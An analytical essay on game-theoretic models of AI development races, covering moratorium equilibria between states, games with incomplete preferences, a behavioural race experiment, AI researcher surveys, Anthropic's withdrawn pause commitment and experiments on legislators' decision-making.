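*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not mind which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

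Suppose that none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (en).

If this comes to 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. With two teams and μ at 1, maximum enmity gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk. In this example, the chance of disaster at maximum enmity rises to two in three if each team knows its own capability.

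### When a moratorium serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, builds on this work to ask when two states would each find it in their own interest to pause the development of superintelligence. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition until there is scientific consensus that development would be safe. Each state either pauses or races. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, a figure the paper bases on surveys of experts. Four variables determine the rest:

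- **Capability gap (Δ):** how far the leading state, the Frontrunner, is ahead of the other, the Laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (W):** how much a state loses if its rival wins safely. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W.
- **Cost of losing control (C):** the harm to each state from an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ):** how unpredictable the race is. A lead in capability matters less when σ is high.

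When both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning, for example from 50 to 82 per cent if the two are evenly matched and σ is 0.1.

Each state therefore has two thresholds. Let L be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice. It will pause alongside a pausing rival if

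C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1,

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (0.85W / 0.15) × (exp(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1.

These thresholds divide the possibilities into four "strategic worlds".

| World | What the states do | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Fear of a rival's victory outweighs fear of catastrophe | Both race |
| Trust | Each pauses if the other pauses and races if the other races | Both pause, or both race |
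| Safe Harmony | Fear of catastrophe outweighs the gain from racing | Both pause |
| Subversion | The Frontrunner prefers to pause, but the Laggard sees a chance to overtake | Only the Laggard races |

For evenly matched states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds for C are about 1.6 and 8.9. A C below 1.6 produces Preemption, one between 1.6 and 8.9 produces Trust, and a higher one produces Safe Harmony. When the cost C is 2, these states are in the Trust world. If the Frontrunner were strong enough to win nine times in ten, the same cost would produce Subversion. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for evenly matched states to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's odds.

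The paper argues that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. It cites open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the creation of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that many people now put C higher than they used to, but we cannot tell from it whether any government's C is nearer to 1.6 or to 8.9.

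A government may not have a value for C. To give one, its officials would have to express human extinction, or the permanent loss of human control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning a race. Suppose they find any multiple between 1 and 12 reasonable. If the states are evenly matched, the model predicts that both race at one end of this range and both pause at the other. The model also assumes that C is an objective fact and is the same for both states. The paper suggests that later work allow for different beliefs about C and for politics within each state.

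### Equilibrium when players have gaps in their rankings

In a Nash equilibrium, no player prefers to deviate alone. A player with complete preferences must then consider her choice at least as good as every alternative, given what the others do. One with incomplete preferences may instead be unable to rank her choice against an alternative. Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho (2025), in *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences*, follow the usual convention of counting such a case as an equilibrium.

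A modeller can find these equilibria by filling the gaps in the players' preferences in every possible way and solving each resulting game with ordinary methods. Each player's preferences are replaced by a complete ranking that agrees with hers wherever she has one, and different players' gaps can be filled in different ways. *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences* (Bade, 2005) proved that a combination of strategies is an equilibrium of the original game exactly when it is an equilibrium of at least one of these completed games.

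If an outcome is an equilibrium after the gaps are filled, nobody preferred to deviate from it in the original game, because the completed rankings keep every preference the players already had. Conversely, if nobody prefers to deviate in the original game, the modeller can fill each player's gaps in favour of what she is already doing, which makes the outcome an equilibrium of that completed game.

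Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, had already proved a result of this kind for payoffs that list amounts of different things, such as ships, men and money, whose relative values nobody knows. In his games, one player loses whatever amount of each thing the other gains. He showed that a modeller can find every equilibrium by giving each player a set of weights on these things and solving the resulting games. The two players' weights may differ, so they can disagree about how many men a ship is worth.

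The problem came from a military study. In a historical note to Shapley and Rigby (1959), *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, Fred Rigby recalls that his group was analysing how one force could obstruct another's movement. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and some losses for the moving force. The analysts assumed there must be an exchange rate between time and losses, but their attempts to estimate it "failed completely". They tried several arbitrary rates instead, which Rigby considered unsatisfactory.

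Trying different weights can miss some equilibria. In an example from Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues, a player's three options, given what her rival does, score (4, 4), (3, 6) and (6, 3) on two criteria. No option beats (4, 4) on both criteria, so choosing it can be part of an equilibrium. But no set of weights selects it, because the other two options average 4.5 on each criterion, so at least one of them always has a weighted score above 4. An official who cares mainly about avoiding a low score on either criterion would still choose (4, 4). Bade's theorem covers her choice, because a completion need not be a weighted sum, but a modeller who tried only weighted sums would miss it.

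This equilibrium disappears if players can randomise and care only about average scores. Tossing a coin between the other two options gives an average of (4.5, 4.5), which beats (4, 4) on both criteria. Shapley's theorem allows for randomising in this way, so the example does not contradict it.

However, players do not always care about average scores. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs* (Ropke, Roijers and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who values a journey by multiplying its speed by its comfort. If half her journeys score 0 for speed and 2 for comfort, and the other half score 2 for speed and 0 for comfort, each journey is worth 0 to her, but the average scores of 1 and 1 give a value of 1. Someone who commutes every day might reasonably judge by the average. A government deciding once whether to race to superintelligence has less reason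 to judge that way, because it will get only one of the results.

### A race game with unsettled weights

Suppose two governments each choose whether to pause or race, and each cares about its advantage over the other and about safety. The table shows one government's payoffs as (advantage, safety). The other government faces the same table.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | (0, 0) | (−3, −2) |
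| **Race** | (3, −2) | (0, −4) |

Whatever its rival does, a government that races instead of pausing gains 3 points of advantage and loses 2 points of safety. If it puts a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on advantage, the net gain from racing is

3(1 − w) − 2w = 3 − 5w.

Racing is therefore better if w is below 0.6, and pausing is better if it is above 0.6. When both governments have a weight of 0.55, they both race and each gets −2.2, although each would have got 0 if both had paused. When both have a weight of 0.65, they both pause.

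Now suppose that neither government has settled on a weight, and each finds any value between 0.5 and 0.7 reasonable. Racing is 0.5 better than pausing at one end of the range and 0.5 worse at the other, so neither government can rank the two. Neither prefers to switch from whatever it is doing, so all four combinations of choices are equilibria.

Bade's theorem gives the same answer. Filling the gaps in both governments' preferences with 0.55 leads both to race, and filling them with 0.65 leads both to pause. If one government gets 0.55 and the other 0.65, the first races and the second pauses. So two governments with the same incomplete preferences and the same options can behave differently.

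Mutual racing and mutual pausing are also both stable in the Trust world, but there because each state wants to do what the other does. A credible promise by one to pause is therefore enough to make the other pause. In the game with unsettled weights, such a promise has no effect, because the net gain from racing is 3 − 5w whatever the rival does. A diplomat who saw only that both states were racing could not tell whether they distrusted each other or had not decided how much weight to give safety.

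### What an unsettled weight changes

A point estimate of the weight w gives false precision. The model predicts that the government races if w is estimated at 0.58 and pauses if w is estimated at 0.62, though the government finds both weights reasonable.

Point estimates can also exaggerate the effect of incentives. Suppose that sanctions reduce the advantage from racing from 3 points to 2.5. Racing is then better only if w is below about 0.56, so a government with a fixed weight of 0.58 switches to pausing. A government with a range of 0.5 to 0.7 still cannot rank the options. It would prefer pausing only if the sanctions reduced the advantage to 2, and racing only if the advantage rose to about 4.7.

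Under Bewley's rule, a government with no settled preference between racing and pausing keeps to the status quo. Two such governments will continue to race if they are already racing, and will keep to a moratorium if they are already observing one. The modeller therefore has to know what each government regards as the status quo. A moratorium that lasts until a legislature repeals it makes pausing the default, but one that expires after six months may make racing the default even while it is in force.

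The rule could also describe a government whose ministers have each made up their minds. Suppose one minister puts a weight of 0.5 on safety and another 0.7, and they can change policy only if both agree. The first will veto a move from racing to pausing, and the second will veto the reverse.

An argument can settle whether the governments race or pause if it raises the lower end of the range above 0.6. Suppose both governments become convinced that safety deserves a weight of at least 0.61. Racing is then worse at every weight they accept, and mutual pausing is the only equilibrium left. This fits a general result that adding preferences while keeping the existing ones can remove equilibria but never create new ones. The result comes from *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026), which uses games with incomplete preferences to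 plan the movements of several agents under legal rules. If the argument convinces only one government, that government pauses and the other may still race or pause.

An argument that raised only the upper end of the range, from 0.7 to 0.9, would leave all four equilibria in place. The middle of the range would rise from 0.6 to 0.7, so a survey that asked officials for a single best estimate might record more concern about safety. But neither government would have a decisive reason to pause, because each would still accept some weights at which racing is better.

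New evidence can have the same effect as an argument about weights. If tests showed that racing lowers safety by 3 points instead of 2, the net gain from racing would be 3 − 6w. Pausing would then be as good as racing at a weight of 0.5 and better at every higher weight, so both governments would prefer to pause without having settled their weights.

### Whether a model that allows everything predicts anything

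With unsettled weights, the game allows all four possible outcomes. A critic can object that no observation could contradict such a model. Gerasimou (2018), in *Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences*, acknowledges the "often severe multiplicity" of equilibria in games where players have several criteria. This multiplicity arises because a player with gaps in her ranking clearly prefers fewer alternatives to any given outcome, so she has fewer reasons to leave it.

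Kokkala, Poropudas and Virtanen (2015) raise a further difficulty in *Rationalizable Strategies in Games With Incomplete Preferences*. A player who cannot rank her equilibrium choice against an alternative has no clear reason to stick to it. For example, a racing government with an unsettled weight could switch to pausing without acting against its preferences. Shapley also thought the case for his kind of equilibrium was weaker when the players' interests were not directly opposed, as is true of two governments that would both suffer from an accident.

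Models with complete preferences can have several equilibria too. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms run a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. When this risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can hold back to let safety research catch up. In between, both patterns are equilibria, even though each firm simply maximises expected profit. (These results are for strategies that depend only on how far each firm and safety research have got.)

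The critic's complaint therefore applies more widely, but this does not make the race game more informative. A modeller can make the game more informative in several ways.

#### Reporting a range

Suppose that all teams in the standard race model have the same unsettled level of enmity, between 0.5 and 1. With two teams, μ at 1 and no information about capabilities, the chance of disaster is then between zero and 50 per cent. Reporting only the 33 per cent that corresponds to an enmity of 0.75 would hide how much the result depends on the level of enmity, which nobody has measured.

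Such ranges can narrow quickly as a modeller learns more. Kokkala and colleagues analyse a game from Bade in which two firms choose how much to produce and care about both profits and sales. They look for rationalizable strategies, those a player could sensibly choose given what the other might sensibly do. If nothing is known about how the firms weigh profits against sales, any output from 0 to 1 qualifies. If both firms value a unit of profit at least as much as 2 units of sales, the range shrinks to between 0.17 and 0.67. If they value a unit of profit at least as much as 10 units of sales, the range is 0.3 to 0.4. Two firms that cared only about profit would each produce 0.33.

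Kokkala and colleagues also proved that adding preferences never makes a new strategy rationalizable. A modeller can therefore start with only the assumptions she is sure of, without wrongly excluding any strategy. Rigby made a similar case for Shapley's method in 1959. He pointed out that the set of equilibria may be small even when the weights are unknown, and that it limits the range over which anyone needs to compare them. In the race game, a researcher needs to know only whether a government would accept a weight below 0.6, not the exact value of w.

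#### Looking for results that hold for every completion

Some conclusions hold however the players complete their preferences. In the race game, mutual racing gives each government (0, −4) and mutual pausing gives it (0, 0), so both prefer mutual pausing at any positive weight on safety. If both are racing, they should accept a binding agreement to pause together, even though neither has decided whether it would pause alone.

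The same is not true if only one of them is racing, because the racer would have to exchange (3, −2) for (0, 0), and it cannot rank those. So in this game, a government that pauses first may make an agreement harder to reach.

Comparisons can also be more robust than the figures being compared. If enmity is still between 0.5 and 1, adding a third team to the standard model raises the range for the chance of disaster from 0–50 per cent to 33–67 per cent. The two ranges overlap, but the third team increases the risk at every level of enmity between 0.5 and 1.

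An unsettled value sometimes has no effect on a decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence in which a state that waits suffers just as much if its rival's system causes a catastrophe. Waiting does not make a catastrophe less likely either, so the point at which a state deploys its system does not depend on how bad the catastrophe would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that the severity does matter, because in its model a state that pauses lowers the risk. Whether a government needs to settle how bad a catastrophe would be therefore depends partly on the factual question of whether its own restraint would make one less likely.

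#### Adding evidence on how people break ties

A modeller can also add a rule, such as Bewley's, for how unsettled players choose. If each government instead chooses as if by tossing a coin, each of the four outcomes has a 25 per cent chance. Laboratory experiments on AI races could provide evidence about which rule people follow.

Gerasimou instead proposes narrowing down the equilibria without such evidence. His method repeatedly removes any strategy if another is at least as good on every criterion, whatever the rival does, and sometimes better. In one of his examples, this leaves one of two equilibria. It removes nothing from the race game, because racing is always better for advantage and pausing is always better for safety.

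Evidence about behaviour can also show whether a government's weight is unsettled or only unknown to the modeller. The same four outcomes are possible if each government has a fixed weight between 0.5 and 0.7 that the modeller does not know. If such a government races once, the modeller can infer that its weight is no higher than 0.6 and should expect it to race again if it faces the same choice. The modeller can infer much less from the choice of a government with no settled weight. Changing the default could distinguish the two cases. A government with a fixed weight below 0.6 would want to end a moratorium it had inherited, while an unsettled government that follows Bewley's rule would keep it.

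## AI developers and researchers

Race models depend on assumptions about how people behave when a rival is close behind, but researchers have rarely tested them directly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online participants run competing technology companies.

### A race between pairs of participants

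In every round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two companies split it if they were tied.

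Choosing Unsafe could lead to a setback at the end, which wiped out all of the winner's earnings. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the pair. One who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

Suppose a race lasts nine rounds. Two companies that always choose Safe earn 9 + 50 = 59 each. Two that always choose Unsafe earn 18 + 50 = 68 each if there is no setback, but the risk of one lowers the average to 61.2 at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, 27.2 at 60 per cent and 6.8 at 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han compared always choosing Safe, always choosing Unsafe, and two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one opening with Safe and the other with Unsafe. Among these, the equilibrium strategies at 10 and 60 per cent open with Unsafe. At 90 per cent, the only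 equilibrium is to open with Safe and then copy the rival.

Participants' behaviour did not shift in this way. The researchers had preregistered a comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent conditions before collecting the data, and found almost no difference in how often people chose Unsafe. Participants' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice among gambles, did not predict what they did in the race either. The researchers added the 10 per cent condition later. After the first round, people chose Unsafe slightly more often in that condition than in the other two, but the difference could be due to chance.

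Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that 338 participants made after the first round. The clearest involved the rival's last move. When the companies were level and a participant had just chosen Safe, her odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if her rival had just chosen Unsafe, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. This does not prove that one move caused the next, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened so far.

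The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for first-round choices (p = 0.048 with the control, p = 0.113 without). After a round in which only the participant had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, with those further ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

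The paper attributes the pattern to fear of falling behind, but the rules offer a simpler explanation. Only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who expects to lose and cares only about money would choose Unsafe every round, even without fear, because it pays more at no risk.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for research, and were not AI developers; 44 per cent were South African. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI accident could hurt many other people. The experiment therefore cannot show how much people care about others' safety. It does suggest that measuring someone's attitude to gambles may be a poor way to predict how they will act in a race.

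Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven AI language models play the same race, and first checked whether the models could follow it. Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing how they had to state their choice, could change their later moves even though the rules stayed the same. Models that chose Unsafe about equally often differed in how they responded to risk, to rivals and to their position. Simulated players like these are therefore a poor substitute for people, and there is even less reason to use them in place of AI developers.

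### How the question changes a forecast

Developers' decisions also depend on what they expect AI to do and when. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents, chosen at random, gave the probability that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10, 50 and 90 per cent.

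The two questions concern the same beliefs, so the answers should be similar. But respondents who gave probabilities forecast a 50 per cent chance in 34 years, and those who gave years forecast it in 17. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 found a difference in the same direction. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast moved 13 years earlier, less than the 17-year gap between the two questions.

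Another gap in the same survey is harder to interpret. With both ways of asking combined, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform people at all tasks by 2047, but in all occupations only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the dates should be close. This may be a framing effect, like a manager's failure to see that two descriptions of a filter are equivalent. But only the respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations had first considered several particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, so the two groups may have been imagining different futures.

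Wording also affected answers about danger. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The results of a race model that takes its probability of catastrophe from expert surveys, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* does, may therefore depend on how the survey questions were worded.

These answers are all beliefs and do not show what the researchers want. AI has also progressed faster than many of the forecasts predicted, and the forecasts were already moving earlier when the survey took place. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents in 2023 expected 21 to become feasible sooner than respondents had a year before. The survey is still useful evidence of how much the form of a question can change an expert's answer.

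### Whether researchers care how a model is treated

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring what researchers want. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, they surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. Respondents imagined that they worked at a technology company ten years in the future and had come to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience, which can include pleasure and pain. Some then read that the company had safeguards to make painful experiences less likely, others that it had none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. The table shows the percentage who supported the project.

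| Information about safeguards | AI researchers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| None given | 54 | 42 |
| Safeguards in place | 56 | 48 |
| No safeguards | 22 | 21 |

The descriptions give different facts, so this is not a framing effect. Telling people that there were no safeguards greatly reduced support, while telling them that there were safeguards made no significant difference, perhaps because many had already assumed there were. Researchers were somewhat more supportive than the public overall, but both groups seem to care how the model is treated. A utility function that included only a researcher's pay and technical progress would miss this. However, opposing an imaginary project carries no risk, whereas an employee who objected to a real one might lose her job.

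The survey also shows why a model should not treat "AI researchers" as a single player. The researchers were split on whether governments should already be passing regulation on AI systems with subjective experience (41 per cent agreed and 40 per cent disagreed), so an average of their views would describe neither group.

Dreksler and colleagues also asked when such systems would exist, using both question formats from the 2023 survey. This time the format made no significant difference, so a modeller cannot correct every forecast by a standard amount. Both surveys sampled researchers who had published papers, whether or not they built the most advanced systems, and only 6 per cent of those who received Dreksler and colleagues' invitation took part.

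### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Company documents give more direct evidence about the people who build AI systems. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a Responsible Scaling Policy describing the safeguards it would require as its models became more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, in force from 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit the company to following those recommendations if other companies don't.

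A new policy need not mean new preferences. Suppose a company values the possible results as follows.

| | Rivals pause | Rivals continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 10 | 1 |
| **Company continues** | 8 | 4 |

If a company thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that rivals will pause, pausing is worth 7.3 to it and continuing 6.8, so it promises to pause. If it later lowers its estimate to 20 per cent, pausing is worth 2.8 and continuing 4.8, so it withdraws the promise although it wants the same things as before. It would also withdraw if it still thought the chance was 70 per cent but had come to value getting ahead of paused rivals at 10 instead of 8, because continuing would then be worth 8.2.

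#### Changed circumstances

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement: tests often could not settle whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place without help. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

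However, Anthropic concedes in the new policy that the situation it wants to avoid, in which a careful developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It also says that in 2023 it already expected some later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by the time it needed them. Much of the change was therefore in what it expected governments and rivals to do. This is a change in beliefs, like lowering the chance from 70 to 20 per cent in the example.

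#### A pledge that was always conditional

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, note that the earlier policies contained an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, extended it to any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore close to absolute for its first year and much more conditional after that, so part of the reversal came before February 2026.

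Many people nevertheless took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. They also report disagreement about whether the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

The default also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones if rivals adopt them or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to similar conduct, but a breach of the old one would have been easier to notice. Williams and Freund add that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted others to act.

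#### Changed preferences

It is hard to rule out that Anthropic's leaders came to care more about winning, because they could have given the same public explanation if they had. But the company kept its existing safeguards, which counts against this reading. So does its promise to delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, unless it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

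Other facts are harder to explain by competition alone. Williams and Freund list commitments Anthropic could easily have made whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation to solve it. Even so, they came to view the new policy more favourably, because they prefer openness about constraints to promises a company will not keep.

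The timing also resembles present bias, since Anthropic withdrew the promise as its most expensive requirements drew closer. But a company that had become less hopeful of outside help would do the same. A company's decisions also depend on several people. Under the policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes and the board approves them, so a new majority could reverse a promise without any individual changing her mind.

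The documents best support the explanation that expectations changed, and that this change affected a promise that had become more conditional in 2024. A stronger test would come if Anthropic gained a clear lead and could not show that its next model was safe, since the policy would then require a delay. But the company itself judges whether it has such a lead, and it can change the rule. It issued three further versions of the policy between April and the end of May 2026.

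### What people inside the companies say

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for such a slowdown.

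The letter shows that many people in the field would prefer a coordinated slowdown, but not what share of any company's staff agree, because people who disagree do not sign and signing requires little sacrifice. Signers could also keep racing in the meantime, as the governments with unsettled weights might do until they could agree to pause together. Critics attribute the executives' support to self-interest, because government intervention could protect established companies and their profits from new competitors.

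### Whether competition makes staff views irrelevant

A defender of the simple model can accept this evidence about what people want and deny that it matters. The economist Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms may behave as if they maximised profit even if nobody makes the calculation, because firms that behave otherwise tend to lose money and disappear. An AI company that delays a model may lose customers, then the revenue to buy computing power, then its investors and best researchers. Its leaders must either speed up or leave the most advanced work to people who will. A modeller could then predict the company's behaviour from its profit incentives alone, however many of its staff would prefer to slow down.

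Anthropic's account of its reversal supports this argument. The company wrote that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without regulation. The defence is strongest in such cases, where rivals are close together and a company that adopted a safety measure would lose its place.

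A profit-maximising company will not necessarily race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and restraint are both equilibria at some levels of risk, so we cannot predict what the two firms will do from the profit motive alone. Their choices also depend on what each expects the other to do, and their leaders and staff can influence those expectations by what they say and publish. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for longer before releasing them, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. An employee who revealed a hidden model could therefore change the outcome even if both firms cared only about profit.

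Competition also takes time to drive companies out of business. Only a few firms build the most advanced models, and investors fund them partly for profits they expect years from now. A company could therefore act on its leaders' values for a long time before competition forced it to change. Markets also cannot correct some mistakes made in pursuit of profit, because a strategy that eventually causes a catastrophe will look successful if it raises profits every year until then.

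The race experiment gives a further reason for caution, because competition did not by itself make people behave like profit maximisers. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted their results with a model in which players tend to copy strategies that earn more. In the version that fitted best, a player comparing two strategies whose payoffs differed by 20 would switch to the better one only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than by chance. Companies have analysts, more money at stake and longer to learn, so they may respond to incentives much more than these participants did.

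Company structures could also give other aims some influence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the scaling policy normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and most can read the full risk reports. These arrangements give people who are not thinking about profit a chance to slow a release. There is little evidence yet that they have done so at serious cost to the company, and neither the board nor the trust stopped the company from removing its promise to pause.

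A company with a long lead would provide a better test of whether companies maximise profit, because it could delay without being overtaken. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that cares only about profit also pauses when the risk of disaster is high enough. A voluntary delay would therefore be good evidence against profit maximisation only if the danger fell mainly on people outside the company and posed little threat to its future earnings.

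## Legislators and regulators

Politicians who ignore voters risk losing their seats. Political scientists have often assumed that this makes politicians more strategic than the people who elect them. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* by giving the same decision tasks to citizens and sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel.

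### Politicians and citizens on the same tasks

The table shows the percentage of each group who made each choice, according to the study's *Supporting Materials*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled when the options described lives saved | 41 | 36 |
| Gambled when the options described deaths | 80 | 71 |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had lost money | 84 | 71 |
| Picked the economic plan described as current policy | 67 | 64 |

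The first two rows come from a version of the disease problem, which 154 politicians and 1,557 citizens answered. Changing the wording shifted politicians' answers by 39 points and citizens' answers by 35, so the two groups were about equally susceptible to it.

Politicians differed most from citizens over the loan programme. Sheffer and colleagues asked 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens to consider a government that had invested $500 million in loans to small businesses and recovered either $50 million or $200 million less than planned. Officials wanted another $100 million, and projected that it would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Politicians supported the request more than citizens did, which the researchers interpret as a stronger tendency to keep investing because of money already lost.

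That interpretation is open to doubt. Anyone who believed the officials' projection had a good reason to vote yes, and politicians may trust such projections more than citizens do. If past losses made politicians more willing to continue, more of them should have voted for the extension after a larger loss. But 81 per cent did so after the larger loss and 86 per cent after the smaller one, which is not a significant difference. Political ideology doesn't explain the gap between politicians and citizens, because 81 per cent of the politicians who disliked government intervention in the economy still voted to extend the programme.

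In the last task, one economic plan offered 3 per cent growth with a 3 per cent deficit, and the other offered 5 per cent of each. When the first plan was current policy, 69 per cent of politicians chose it, but only 34 per cent did when the second was current policy. The figures for citizens were 68 and 40 per cent, so both groups strongly favoured the status quo. According to the paper's abstract, politicians favour it more than citizens do, but the overall difference is only 3 points and the margins of error overlap.

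Politicians were about as patient as citizens. Given a choice between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years, politicians needed an average of $14.3 million to wait, and citizens $14.6 million. Politicians were more consistent. The researchers excluded inconsistent answers to this task from 30 per cent of politicians and half of citizens. However, the politicians answered in face-to-face interviews and the citizens online, where it is easier to lose concentration.

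Public scrutiny did not seem to help. Some politicians read that an election was a month away and that reporters wanted to know their position on the loans. This made no significant difference to their votes. Similar prompts in the disease and economic tasks also had no significant effect.

### What gets a legislator's attention

Few experiments have tested how officials respond to information about AI. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Some received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only a description of the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about ethics and one about economic and technological competition.

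Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email, and stories by 34 per cent. These are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, 64 would have engaged with the expert information and 67 with the stories. The ethical and economic versions did equally well.

Engagement here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending a webinar. A click does not show that anyone changed their mind, though Schiff and Schiff, in an article about the study, describe stories as at least as persuasive as expert information. A legislator might open a fact sheet on facial recognition to prepare a speech against regulating it. The experiment therefore shows how to get legislators to pay attention to AI, but not how to change their beliefs about it or the weight they give to safety.

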